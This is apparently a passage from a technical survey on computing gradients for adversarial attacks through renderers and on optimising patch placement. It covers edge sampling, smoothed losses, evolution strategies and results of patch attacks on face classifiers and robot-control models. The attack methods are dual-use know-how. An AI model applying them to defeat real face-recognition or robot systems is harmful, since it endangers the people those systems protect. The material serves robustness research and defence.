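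Ordinary sampling misses the boundary term because an edge has no area, so a random point has zero probability of landing on it, however many points the renderer draws.

Now let the white part have an adjustable brightness c, so that the pixel's value is c·p. Here c is a content parameter and p is a placement parameter. The derivative with respect to c is p and comes entirely from the interior term. At p = 0.4, the four samples estimate it as 0.5, and more samples bring the estimate closer to 0.4. The derivative with respect to p is c and comes entirely from the boundary term, so ordinary samples always estimate it as 0.

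A missing boundary term can also slow progress on other parameters. Michel, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributions for Compositionally Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities*, fitted a bell curve with its ends cut off to a complete bell curve by adjusting the mean and both cut-off points. Standard automatic differentiation left the cut-offs at their starting values of −1 and 4. With the boundary terms included, the cut-offs reached their best values of −10 and 10. The mean also converged about ten times faster, even though its own derivative was already correct without those terms.

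### Sampling the edges

Li and colleagues introduced edge sampling in 2018. For edges that the camera can see directly, the method works as follows:

1. It projects the triangles onto the screen and finds the silhouette edges, which form the outlines of objects.
2. It picks one of these edges, with longer edges more likely, and then a random point on it.
3. It traces one light path on each side of the point, a tiny distance apart, and subtracts the two colours. This gives the jump Δf.
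4. It multiplies the jump by the edge's speed, which follows from the chain rule, and corrects for the probability of having picked that edge.

If another object hides the edge, both paths hit that object, so the difference is zero. The interior term is computed from ordinary samples with automatic differentiation.

Li checked the result against finite differences on three small scenes, and the two agreed to within 1%. Edge sampling used 16,000 samples per pixel on the simplest scene and 32,000 on the other two, while finite differences used 1 million and 10 million. Computing the gradients added roughly 10 to 20 times the computation needed to render the image alone.

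Shadows and reflections make edge sampling slower. Which edges form the silhouette depends on the surface point they are viewed from, so the program has to search for them again at every bounce of the light. Kato and colleagues list low speed and noisy gradients as the method's main drawbacks.

Path-space methods avoid this search by starting from an edge. As Zeng and colleagues explain, the program picks a point on an edge and a direction, then extends a line both ways until each end hits a surface. It continues one end to a light and the other to the camera, completing a light path that touches the edge. In 2020, this still took between a few seconds and tens of seconds per image, which Kato and colleagues considered impractical for training a neural network.

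Projective sampling starts from ordinary light paths and moves points on them onto nearby silhouettes. In *Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering*, Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026) use it in Mitsuba 3, a research renderer, to recover object shapes from photographs. They clip the gradients, and a vertex gradient is occasionally not a finite number.

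### Samples that move with the edge

Reparameterisation removes the boundary term by changing the variable of integration. In the black-and-white pixel, substitute x = p·u for the white part. The range from 0 to p becomes a fixed range from 0 to 1, and the pixel's value becomes

I = ∫₀¹ p du = p

The integrand is now p at every u, so each sample has derivative 1 and automatic differentiation gives the correct answer. The samples are fixed in u, so they move with the edge in x.

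Loubet and colleagues introduced an approximate form of this for full renderers in 2019, and Bangaru and colleagues made it unbiased in 2020. The 2019 version does not support perfect mirrors and works poorly when several edges fall within the region that one integral covers.

*Real Cameras are Radiometric* (Harder, Seegräber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to calibrate a camera. The radius of the lens opening is one of the unknowns, so the method draws samples from a disc of fixed size and multiplies them by the radius. The printed calibration pattern also has sharp edges that move with the camera, and blurring the model of the print by 50 micrometres removes the resulting boundary term. These two changes are enough because the program renders only a flat board, without the outlines and shadows that an attack on an ordinary scene has to handle.

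### Blurring the edges

A soft rasteriser replaces the hard edge with a gradual one. According to Kato and colleagues, *Soft Rasterizer* computes a pixel's colour as a weighted sum over triangles, with weights that depend on each triangle's depth and its distance from the pixel on the screen.

In the one-pixel example, this means replacing the test x < p with the S-curve

σ((p − x)/s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

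and s sets the width of the blur. At p = 0.5 with s = 0.1, the same four samples give a derivative of 0.98, close to the true 1. With s = 0.01 they give 0.0002, because the blurred edge fits into the gap between two samples. The blur therefore has to be about as wide as the sample spacing, and this changes the image. With s = 0.1, a point 0.1 beyond the edge has a brightness of 0.27 when it should be black. An attack optimised on the blurred image may weaken in the sharp one, much like an attack that rounds a soft mask.

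Some methods limit the blur. DIB-R uses exact derivatives where a triangle covers the pixel and distance-based weights only for the background. *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs* (2024) keeps the rendered image sharp and widens the edge into a thin band only when it computes the derivative. Ordinary samples can land in this band, so the renderer can reuse them for the derivative.

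Two earlier programs, OpenDR and Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, also keep the sharp image but estimate the derivative from colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Li tested both on a plane that slid sideways under a stationary lamp. Sliding the plane doesn't change the light on it, so the derivative is zero except at the plane's borders. Both programs returned non-zero values near the middle because they treated the bright spot under the lamp as a pattern that moved with the plane.

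Other rasterisers get their gradients from anti-aliasing, the step that smooths jagged edges. They find edges by checking whether neighbouring pixels show different triangles. *DiffSoup* (2026) points out that this check misses edges inside a triangle, such as the border of a shape cut out by a transparency mask.

### A bar visible only by its shadow

In *Constant-Memory Differentiable Light Tracing*, Beresna and Fiume (2026) isolated the effect of the boundary term. In their scene, a glass sphere focuses light onto a floor, and a bar outside the picture casts a sharp-edged stripe of shadow across the bright area. They slid the bar 0.128 units sideways and had an optimiser try to move it back by matching the original image.

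Without the boundary term, the gradient was zero and the bar did not move. With it, three ways of computing the rest of the gradient all returned the bar to within 0.0001 units of its original position in about 40 iterations. The boundary term used projective sampling, with 64 samples per pixel.

The experiment shows that the entire derivative can come from the boundary term, even for an object that the camera cannot see. The search was also easy because it had a known target image and a starting point close to the answer, neither of which an attacker has.

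### When finite differences are preferable

In *A Renderer-Enabled Framework for Computing Parameter Estimation Lower Bounds in Plenoptic Imaging*, Sambasivan, Coulter and colleagues (2026) chose finite differences although they had access to differentiable renderers. They wanted to know how precisely an observer could locate a hidden object from the light it reflects onto nearby surfaces, so they had to calculate how each pixel changes as the object moves or grows.

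One test compared the differentiable renderer's gradients with finite differences on a rendered box containing a red ball. Both were fairly clean for the ball's colour. For its position and radius, the differentiable renderer produced clusters of stray pixels with extreme values, and raising the number of samples per pixel from 4,096 to 16,384 made them stand out even more. Finite differences, computed with a step of 1 cm and averaged over 16 rounds of rendering, produced no such clusters.

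Sambasivan and colleagues attribute the stray pixels to the small number of light paths that touch the ball's outline. Moving the ball changes visibility only at that outline, whereas changing its colour affects every path that hits it.

Their second reason was that when light bounced several times, differentiable rendering took 25 to 30 times as much computation as rendering the image, and much more memory. A central finite difference needs two renders per parameter, so it took less computation for fewer than about 15 parameters. An attacker would need only 12 renders for the six numbers of an object's pose.

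This seems to conflict with Li's comparison, in which finite differences needed far more samples. Step size probably explains the difference. Li needed a small step to reproduce the derivative at one point, and small steps amplify sampling noise. A 1 cm step gives the average slope over 2 cm, which is less exact but less noisy. Sambasivan and colleagues add that finite differences are not better in general, because gradient descent tolerates some noise.

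### Which parameters move edges

The table sorts common scene parameters by whether their derivatives need a boundary term.

| Parameter | Effect on the image | Boundary term |
|---|---|---|
| Texture colours | Changes colours inside fixed outlines | Not needed |
| Colour and brightness of lights | Changes shading inside fixed outlines | Not needed |
| Surface roughness | Changes highlights and reflections | Not needed |
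| Vertex positions, object pose | Moves outlines and shadows | Needed |
| Camera position and angle | Moves outlines across the image | Needed |
| Light position | Changes shading and moves shadow edges | Needed for shadows |

The two groups can interact. A texture's colours are smooth parameters, but if the texture has sharp edges, moving the object moves those edges too. A crisp checkerboard patch would therefore add boundary terms to the derivative with respect to pose. Li's renderer avoids this by interpolating smoothly between texture values. Transparency needs more care, because changing a cut-out mask can move an edge without moving any triangle.

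Some parameters move light without moving an edge. Bending a lens, for example, changes where a ray lands and therefore every later bounce. Beresna and Fiume handle this by tracking how a small shift at one bounce changes the next. Automatic differentiation gives correct gradients here if it follows the path as it moves, but a method that treats the path as fixed would miss the effect.

Smooth parameters can also have noisy gradients. When Hwangbo and colleagues optimised surface materials separately at each vertex, sampling noise and differences between camera views dominated the updates. Pooling the gradients of points with similar materials made the updates more consistent. For an attack, such noise is less serious than a missing boundary term, because taking more samples reduces the noise.

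### Whether the loss is discontinuous

Venkatesh and colleagues' title places attacks on such parameters in "discontinuous spaces". This is literally true for a renderer with fixed sample points, because each time an edge crosses one of a pixel's N equally weighted samples, the pixel jumps by 1/N of the difference in brightness across the edge. If the edge separates black from white, a pixel with one sample switches from one to the other in a single jump. With 4,096 samples, each jump is about 0.0002, far smaller than the step of 1/255 between brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

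An exact pixel average usually has no such jumps. In the one-pixel example, the average is p, which is continuous but has a kink where the edge enters or leaves the pixel. Li describes the finished image as "usually differentiable" once the renderer has averaged over pixels and light sources, even though the light at a single point is not. If the classifier is also continuous, the loss is continuous.

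Averaging over pixels does not smooth every change. If a poster parallel to a wall moves forward through it, every pixel the poster covers changes at the moment it passes the surface. Li's method excludes this case by assuming that objects never pass through each other. Averaging also cannot smooth a change in the number of objects in a scene, because that number is discrete.

A continuous loss can still be very steep. In an image 512 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, turning the camera by 1° moves distant objects near the centre by about eight pixels. A turn of about 0.13° can therefore move an edge across a whole pixel and change that pixel from black to white. Reflections can make the change far more abrupt. In another of Beresna and Fiume's scenes, light travels through a coiled glass guide to a screen. Tilting the guide's wall by a thousandth of a degree steers the light off the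 screen, and the image disappears.

### Correct gradients and useful gradients

The seven-pixel row from the first section shows how a correct gradient can lead to a poor attack. Replace its single white pixel with a white bar, one pixel wide, that slides continuously in front of the row, and let each pixel average the light over its whole area. As the bar moves from pixel 2 (weight 3) towards pixel 3 (weight 2), its leading edge brightens pixel 3 and its trailing edge darkens pixel 2, each at a rate of 0.5. The slope of the score is

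2 · 0.5 − 3 · 0.5 = −0.5

This is the same slope that bilinear interpolation gave. The boundary terms are correct, but the bar still gets stuck at pixel 2 for the same reason as before.

Engstrom and colleagues' gradient attack on rotations and shifts failed similarly on real classifiers, so adding the boundary term would help most when the search starts near a good pose.

Local optima are a problem even when the target image is known. Li fitted 177 camera, material and lighting parameters to a photograph of a room. To help avoid local optima, the search started with 64 × 64 images and raised the resolution to 512 × 512 in eight stages. Each pixel in the smallest image covers an 8 × 8 block of the largest, so early derivatives cover a wider area around each edge. This may help less in an attack, because a classifier can respond differently to a coarse image, and the best pose at low resolution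 may not be the best at full resolution.

An inaccurate gradient can be more useful than an exact one if it draws on a wider area of the image. Kato and colleagues say OpenDR aims to produce gradients that are useful for optimisation, even at the expense of accuracy. Its successor, Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, originally also used pixels away from the object's boundary, and its gradients depended on whether brightening or darkening those pixels would lower the loss. *Soft Rasterizer* gathers information from across the whole image.

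Another approach, a form of randomised smoothing, averages the renderer's output over a range of poses or positions without changing the renderer. Beresna and Fiume cite a 2023 method by Fischer and Ritschel that does this to detect the effects of larger movements, though its gradients are noisier when there are many parameters.

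## Estimating the gradient of a smoothed loss

Averaging the loss over random placements around the current one lets an attack use information from beyond the immediate neighbours. The attack can estimate the gradient of this average from loss values alone, so the method also works for whole-pixel patch locations and renderers without derivatives. However, the estimates are noisy, and the placement with the highest average loss may not be the one with the highest loss.

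### Averaging over nearby placements

The smoothed loss is

F(θ) = E[ f(θ + σε) ]

where f(θ) is the ordinary loss as a function of the parameters θ, ε is a vector of independent random numbers from a standard Gaussian, σ sets how far the samples spread, and E is the average over all draws of ε.

The row of seven grey pixels shows how averaging can help. For simplicity, the table uses a plain average over three or five neighbouring positions instead of the Gaussian, and treats the gain at positions outside the row as zero.

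| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with the better colour | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average over 3 positions | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2 |
| Average over 5 positions | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The one-pixel search gets stuck at pixel 2 when it uses the original gains, but with the five-position average it climbs from there to pixel 5. Switching to the three-position average then takes it to pixel 6, the joint optimum, where it stays when the averaging ends.

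The search has to start with the five-position average and then narrow it. A search that kept the five-position average would finish at pixel 5, where the actual gain is only 1, and one that started with the three-position average would never get past pixel 3. *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing* (2022), which applies this kind of averaging to renderers, also concludes that the smoothing has to shrink during the search for the result to solve the original problem.

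### Two estimates of the same gradient

If the derivative and the average can change places, then

∇F(θ) = E[ ∇f(θ + σε) ]

The first-order estimate follows directly: draw N random perturbations, compute the gradient of the loss at each by backpropagation, and average the results.

The zeroth-order estimate avoids differentiating the loss. Let z = θ + σε be a sampled point and p(z; θ) its probability density, so that

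F(θ) = ∫ f(z) p(z; θ) dz

The loss at a fixed point z does not depend on θ. Only the density does, and for a Gaussian its gradient is p(z; θ) · (z − θ)/σ², which equals p(z; θ) · ε/σ. Therefore

∇F(θ) = E[ f(θ + σε) · ε/σ ]

The estimate averages the random directions, each weighted by the loss it produced. In practice, one first subtracts a constant from the loss, usually f(θ). This doesn't change the estimate's expected value, because ε has mean zero, and it usually reduces the noise.

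*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares the two estimates for controlling simulated physical systems. It proves that the zeroth-order estimate is unbiased, meaning its average equals ∇F, even if the loss has jumps. It also proves that the first-order estimate is unbiased under stronger conditions, which rule out jumps.

Both results concern the gradient of the smoothed loss. *Sign-OPT* (2019) points out that the zeroth-order method gives a biased estimate of the gradient of the original loss f.

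### A step and a steep ramp

To illustrate the problem, let f be a step function that is 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards, with θ = 0 and σ = 1. The smoothed loss at θ is the probability that θ + ε is at least zero, and its slope at θ = 0 is the height of the standard Gaussian density at zero, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Every first-order sample is 0, because random points miss the jump just as a renderer's ordinary samples miss the boundary term. Their variance is therefore also 0, so the samples show no sign of an error.

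The zeroth-order samples are 0 when ε is negative and ε otherwise. Their average is 0.399, the correct value. A single sample has a standard deviation of 0.58, so an average of 100 samples is typically off by about 0.06.

Making the loss continuous does not fully solve the problem. Replacing the step with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 makes the first-order estimate unbiased. A sample hits the ramp with probability of about 0.004, and the slope there is 100, so the average is again 0.399. But 100 samples will all miss the ramp with probability 0.996^100, or about 67%, in which case the estimate is again zero with zero variance. If exactly one sample hits, the estimate is 1, two and a half times the true value.

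Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". The estimate is correct on average over infinitely many batches, but most batches of a realistic size give the same wrong answer. The true variance of a first-order sample is about 40 here and is inversely proportional to the ramp's width. Matching the accuracy of 100 zeroth-order samples would take about 11,600 first-order ones. The blurred edge in the previous section failed the same way when its blur was narrower than the gap between two samples.

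First-order estimates can also be noisy without any near-jump. Suh and colleagues simulated a double pendulum, a chaotic system in which small changes grow over time, and found that the first-order estimate became noisier than the zeroth-order one when the simulation was long enough.

### Noise and the number of parameters

The zeroth-order estimate has its own weakness. For a loss whose size never exceeds B, Suh and colleagues' bound on its variance reduces, in the simplest case, to

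variance ≤ B² · n / (N σ²)

where n is the number of parameters and N the number of samples. The slope of the loss does not appear, so a steep ramp does no harm. But the bound grows with n. For an 8 × 8 colour patch, it is 96 times larger for the 192 content values than for the two location coordinates.

A small experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) is consistent with this. It measured how closely the direction of each attack matched that of a theoretically optimal perturbation, with 1 meaning the same direction. In the smaller of two test configurations, PGD scored 0.95 and SPSA, a zeroth-order method, scored 0.86. In the other, which was three times as large, PGD scored 0.97 and SPSA 0.79.

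It is therefore natural to use a first-order estimate for content and a zeroth-order estimate for placement, and the same samples can serve both. At each random placement, the attack computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the patch's colours. It then uses the losses to update the placement and the averaged colour gradients to update the content. However, this fits one patch to the whole spread of placements. It smooths L(c, ℓ) for the current content c, whereas a fair comparison of placements needs φ(ℓ), the loss with the best content for each placement.

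Reusing old samples also limits noise. *Zero Grads* (2023) trains a small neural network to approximate the smoothed loss near the current parameters and follows the network's gradient. Because the network changes only gradually, it evens out the noise between batches. The method worked on graphics problems with many parameters, where traditional gradient-free searches often failed to converge.

When patch locations must be whole pixels, σ can be too small to be useful. If a patch sits at a whole pixel and σ is 0.2 pixels, rounding returns about 97.5% of the samples to the starting location, and those evaluations provide no information about other locations. In *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies*, de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2026) describe a related flaw in rounded Gaussian steps, where two steps of equal length can round to very different moves, or to no move at all. They instead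 sample whole-number steps directly, with the probability of a step of size k proportional to q^|k| for some q between 0 and 1. On artificial whole-number problems, their method was competitive with versions of CMA-ES adapted to integers, with the clearest advantage in high dimensions. A patch location has only two coordinates, so the gain there may be small.

### Mixing the two estimates

An attack with access to both estimates can combine them:

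g = α · g₁ + (1 − α) · g₀

where g₁ is the first-order estimate, g₀ the zeroth-order one and α a weight between 0 and 1. If the two are independent and unbiased, the combination with the least variance has

α = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁)

where V₀ and V₁ are the variances of g₀ and g₁. This rule is called inverse-variance weighting. It fails on the ramp whenever all the samples miss. The measured V₁ is then 0, so α is 1 and the combined gradient is 0. If one sample in 100 does hit the ramp, the measured variance per sample jumps to 100 and the first-order weight drops to about 0.3%. The rule thus copes with noise that shows up in the samples, but not with noise that the samples miss.

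Suh and colleagues' safeguard, the alpha-order batched gradient (AoBG), checks g₁ against g₀. It limits the weight so that

r + α · B ≤ γ

where B is now the distance between the two estimates, r is a margin for the sampling error of g₀, and γ is the largest error the user will accept. For example, suppose g₁ = 0 and g₀ = 0.40 on the ramp, with r = 0.1 and γ = 0.2. The weight can then be at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.40 = 0.25, and the combined gradient is 0.30 instead of 0. If r is larger than γ, AoBG uses the zeroth-order estimate alone.

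Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) object in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that this safeguard relies on the noisier estimate. With few samples, r is large and AoBG discards first-order gradients when their low noise would help most. The user also has to choose γ for each task, and the values in the paper's experiments ranged from 0.005 to 10⁸.

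Their replacement, Discontinuity Detection Composite Gradient (DDCG), looks for a mismatch between losses and gradients. If the loss varies a lot between samples, its gradient should either be large on average or vary too. DDCG uses inverse-variance weighting only if

v + e ≥ 2(1 − c) · Var(f)/σ² − 2‖g₁‖²

and otherwise sets α to 0. Here v is the measured variance of the gradient samples, e is an allowance for error in v, Var(f) is the variance of the sampled losses, and c sets how far the loss may depart from a quadratic curve.

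At the ramp, about half the sampled losses are 0 and half are 1, so Var(f) is 0.25. If c = 0.3 and no samples land on the ramp, the right side is 0.35 and v is 0. DDCG then detects the problem and switches to the zeroth-order estimate, unless e exceeds 0.35. On a straight slope, the g₁ term makes the right side negative, so there is no false alarm.

DDCG's test needs fewer samples than AoBG's when there are many parameters. In a simple linear problem with d parameters, AoBG's test statistic needed about (d + 1)/2 times as many samples for the same relative precision. That is a factor of about 65 for 128 parameters, but only 1.5 for a two-coordinate patch location. For patch placement, it probably matters more that DDCG needs less tuning.

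### What the control experiments found

Suh and colleagues tested the estimates on small physics problems. When a ball had to clear a wall, the first-order search stalled on a flat part of the loss, while the zeroth-order search and AoBG found the optimum. When one block pushed another through a soft spring, first-order gradients worked better, but zeroth-order gradients worked better when the spring was 100 times stiffer. In a tennis-like game with 21 parameters, the first-order search still missed many balls, and AoBG solved the game slightly faster than the zeroth-order search.

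Onoda and colleagues reran these experiments. Inverse-variance weighting did stall in the friction and tennis tasks, where AoBG and DDCG kept improving. With only three samples in the soft-spring task, AoBG switched to zeroth-order gradients and slowed down, while DDCG kept using first-order ones. In the stiff-spring task, however, AoBG and DDCG both produced weights close to those of inverse-variance weighting, which suggests that ordinary noise caused the difficulty there. DDCG used c = 0.3 throughout, and any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave nearly the same results in the optimisation tasks.

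The same pattern appeared in three standard robotics tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, moving a simulated hopper, and moving a simulated four-legged "ant". For these, Onoda and colleagues used IVW-H, which applies inverse-variance weighting separately to each time step and each component of the robot's action, and has no test for discontinuities. They made the contacts 10 times stiffer for the ant and 50 times stiffer for the hopper to see whether empirical bias would become the main problem.

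IVW-H still achieved the highest rewards on both tasks. AoBG did not beat plain inverse-variance weighting on either, even with γ tuned between 10 and 10⁶. On the pole task, every method except the purely zeroth-order one reached a similar reward. Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance was the main obstacle in these tasks.

Both papers study control, and neither tests adversarial inputs. The robotics result probably carries over to only some placement parameters. Stiff contacts produce large gradients in at least some samples. A patch pasted at whole pixels produces none in any sample, so its first-order estimate always has zero variance and inverse-variance weighting would give it all the weight. The attack should leave that estimate out. For interpolated locations, or a renderer that includes the boundary term, the loss is usually continuous and careful variance control may be enough.

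### The closest test on adversarial images

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) also combines a misleading gradient with zeroth-order samples, but for pixel changes. The attacker has score-only access to the target classifier and full access to a surrogate classifier, so it can compute the surrogate's gradient exactly but not the target's. The method skews its random directions towards the surrogate's gradient. It calculates the best amount of skew from an estimate of how similar the two models' gradients are.

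On 1,000 ImageNet images, this reduced the average number of queries per successful attack from 1,309 to 745 against the classifier Inception-v3, and from 673 to 265 against ResNet-50. Success rates stayed at about 98% and 99.6%. A fixed, heavy tilt worked less well. Against Inception-v3, it needed 1,119 queries and succeeded slightly less often than a search without the surrogate.

Their formula also shows why the balance differs between content and placement. With 50 samples and about 270,000 pixel values, the surrogate's gradient works better alone once its cosine similarity to the true gradient exceeds about 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With two parameters, the threshold would be 0.995. The formula assumes a differentiable loss, so it does not strictly apply to a pasted patch, but it suggests that a doubtful gradient can be useful for colours and nearly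 useless for a location.

### Searching over a distribution

So far σ has been fixed. Natural evolution strategies (NES) adjust it during the search by optimising a whole distribution of placements instead of a single one. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, define the objective as the average score of samples from that distribution. Its gradient follows from the same step as the zeroth-order estimate, taken with respect to every parameter of the distribution. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a sample z with loss f(z) contributes

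- f(z) · (z − μ)/σ² to the gradient for μ
- f(z) · ((z − μ)² − σ²)/σ³ to the gradient for σ

The mean moves towards samples with a high loss. The spread grows if those samples lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, and shrinks if they lie closer.

These plain gradients become unstable as the search narrows, because a typical step grows in proportion to 1/σ. A distribution that has almost settled on an optimum can then jump far away from it. NES therefore uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution. With s = (z − μ)/σ, the contributions become

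- f(z) · σ · s for μ
- f(z) · σ · (s² − 1)/2 for σ

and the steps now shrink along with σ.

For example, let μ = 10 and σ = 4 pixels, and suppose that samples at 4, 8, 12 and 18 have losses of 1, 1, 2 and 4. Subtracting the average loss of 2 leaves −1, −1, 0 and 2. The samples' contributions to the update average 6 for μ and 2.75 for σ. With a learning rate of 0.5, the distribution moves to μ = 13 and widens to σ ≈ 5.4, because the sample with the highest loss was far to the right of the mean.

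Wierstra and colleagues also replace raw losses with values based on their rank, so that one extreme loss cannot dominate a step. They restart the search from new points to escape local optima. CMA-ES is a closely related method that adapts the full covariance of its Gaussian.

ViewFool, an NES attack on camera viewpoints, uses one Gaussian, which can only cover one region well. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) therefore replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of several.

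A distribution also tends to collapse. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, point out that the average loss over a distribution can never exceed the highest loss at a single point, so the best distribution puts all its weight on that point. To keep it spread out for use in training, they add a multiple of its entropy, a measure of spread, to the objective:

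maximise E[ L ] + λ · H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the distribution p and λ sets its importance. Dong and colleagues applied this to pixel changes. Their samples were more varied than those from repeated PGD runs, with an average distance of 1.95 between them compared with 1.56, and about equally strong as attacks.

### Distributions of patch locations

*Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) used the same objective for patch placement. Its method, DOPatch, keeps the patch's content fixed, usually as a cartoon sticker, and searches over two location coordinates and a rotation angle, so it tests only the placement half of the joint objective.

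The idea came from trying every location on 100 face photographs. The locations that fooled a face classifier formed clusters, and the clusters for different classifiers partly overlapped. A distribution learned on one classifier should therefore be a good starting point for attacking another.

DOPatch first trains a neural network on a surrogate model. For each photograph, the network outputs the means and standard deviations of five Gaussians, and a tanh function keeps the sampled placements within the image. Training uses first-order gradients through an interpolated paste, with λ = 0.1. All five Gaussians have equal weight at this stage, because learned weights tended to collapse onto one of them.

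The attack then needs only the target model's scores. One version uses NES to adjust the distribution, with 10 samples per step and at most 50 steps. Another uses Bayesian optimisation to search for a single location, fitting a statistical model to the losses seen so far and using it to choose the next location to try. This search stays within three standard deviations of the learned means.

The table gives attack success rates on 1,000 face photographs, with the face classifier FaceNet as the surrogate. RHDE is an earlier method that searches for a sticker's location without a learned distribution. The numbers in brackets are query counts, which appear to be total queries divided by successful attacks, since some exceed the limit for a single image.

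| Search on the target model | SphereFace | MobileFaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDE | 31.3% (2,950) | 65.9% (801) | 43.7% (1,743) | 61.6% (920) |
| Random draws from the learned distribution | 36.6% (1,783) | 83.4% (239) | 28.1% (2,617) | 35.7% (1,863) |
| Bayesian optimisation | 44.5% (639) | 90.6% (73) | 36.7% (895) | 47.4% (579) |
| NES | 61.9% (392) | 96.2% (71) | 53.2% (571) | 65.5% (371) |

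NES succeeded most often on all four models. The learned distribution alone was much less reliable. On ArcFace and CosFace, random draws from it and Bayesian optimisation both did worse than RHDE. Bayesian optimisation probably did worse because it could not leave the region learned on FaceNet, while NES could move the distribution elsewhere. The comparison therefore does not show that searching over distributions is generally better than searching for single points.

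The method also worked on ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The NES version reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 68.8% to 27.5%. It had less effect on ViT-B/16, a transformer-based classifier, whose accuracy fell from 78.2% to 61.4%.

Wei and colleagues then trained face classifiers on placements drawn from the learned distributions. The next table shows how often four attacks succeeded against FaceNet after different kinds of training. GDPA, the location generator described earlier, uses a fixed patch for attacks and a changing one for training.

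| Training | RHDE | GDPA | Bayesian optimisation | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.2% | 53.0% | 84.3% | 83.0% |
| Random patch locations | 21.2% | 19.9% | 59.4% | 31.4% |
| GDPA | 11.4% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 15.4% |
| DOPatch distributions | 4.5% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 6.0% |

With one Gaussian, RHDE still succeeded on 12.9% of the images, compared with 4.8% with three and 4.5% with five. Using more than five brought no further improvement. On ArcFace, DOPatch had a smaller advantage over simpler training. NES succeeded on 2.2% of images after training with random locations and on 1.4% after training with DOPatch.

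### The price of averaging

An entropy term changes the optimum as well as the search. If the distribution can take any shape, the best one gives each placement a probability proportional to exp(L/λ). In the seven-pixel row with the better colour at each position, λ = 1 puts 73% of the probability on pixel 6 and gives an average gain of 3.3. With λ = 4, pixel 6 gets only 26% and the average gain falls to 1.9. The maximum gain is 4 in both cases. The lower average is acceptable in training, where varied examples are useful, but in a robustness test it understates the worst case.

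Smoothing with a fixed width can direct the search towards the wrong region. Suppose the colour stays white, so that the gains are 0.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 1, −4 and 2. The best position is pixel 7, but its neighbour, pixel 6, has the lowest gain, so the three-position average at pixel 7 is −0.67. The highest average is 1, at pixels 2 and 3. Smoothing can therefore hide a narrow vulnerability beside a harmless region, and the search may move away from it.

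The attack can recover part of the loss by keeping the worst placement it has sampled, instead of reporting the centre of the final distribution. Each sample is a real placement whose loss has already been computed, so this takes no extra function evaluations. In the example, a single sample at pixel 7 would find the gain of 2, even though the search was moving towards pixel 2 or 3.

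## Searching location and content separately or in turn

A smoothed loss allows a single search over all the parameters. Many patch attacks instead use gradients for the patch's colours and a separate rule for its location. The simplest rules need almost no extra computation, but they may give a location where even the best colours have little effect on the model.

### Four objectives

The table lists four common rules, with c for the colours and ℓ for the location.

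| Rule for the location | What the attack maximises |
|---|---|
| Fix it in advance | L(c, ℓ₀) over c, at one location ℓ₀ |
| Average over it | The average of L(c, ℓ) over random locations, as a function of c |
| Choose it first | A quick score s(ℓ) over ℓ, then L(c, ℓ) over c at the chosen location |
| Alternate | L(c, ℓ) over c with ℓ held still, then over ℓ with c held still, and so on |

Only alternation works directly on the joint objective, although it may stop before reaching the maximum. Averaging has a different optimum. With φ(ℓ) as the best-content loss and E as the average over locations,

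max over c of E[ L(c, ℓ) ] ≤ E[ φ(ℓ) ] ≤ max over ℓ of φ(ℓ)

The left inequality holds because, at each location, no set of colours can do better than the one optimised for that location. The right inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value. In the seven-pixel row, for instance, the average weight is positive, so white is the best colour on average, but the joint optimum uses black.

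Testing patches at only one location can make a classifier seem more robust than it is, even if it was never trained against patches. Rao and colleagues attacked such a classifier of German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset) with 8 × 8 patches. Robust test error was 12.5% with the patch near the top-left corner and 95.4% with random locations. They ran each attack 33 times per image and counted the image as misclassified if any run succeeded, so part of the gap arises because the random attack tried up to 33 locations per image and the fixed attack only one.

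### Averaging over locations

An adversarial image that fools a classifier from one angle often fails from another. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) addressed this with expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution of transformations, such as rotations or changes of viewpoint, and maximises the average log-probability of the target class over that distribution. At each gradient step, the attacker samples new transformations, computes the gradient with respect to the image through each one, and averages the gradients. To limit visible change, EOT constrains the average distance between the altered and original images after applying the same transformation to both.

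EOT draws the location at random, so it needs no derivative with respect to location and works with a patch pasted at whole pixels. Random draws add sampling noise, which *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* reduces by using a large number of them. Its attack on robot models updates one patch 14,000 times and averages each update over eight draws, which vary the patch's rotation, shear, brightness and contrast. The location is random both during optimisation and in the test.

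The adversarial patch reduced the average success rate of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, from 68.75% to 33.2% on four groups of simulated tasks. A patch of random noise reduced it to 48.98% and a plain grey patch to 48.15%, so more than half of the drop came from having any patch at all. The success rate of UniVLA, a second robot model, fell from 93.08% to 45.95% with the adversarial patch and to 67.55% with the noise patch.

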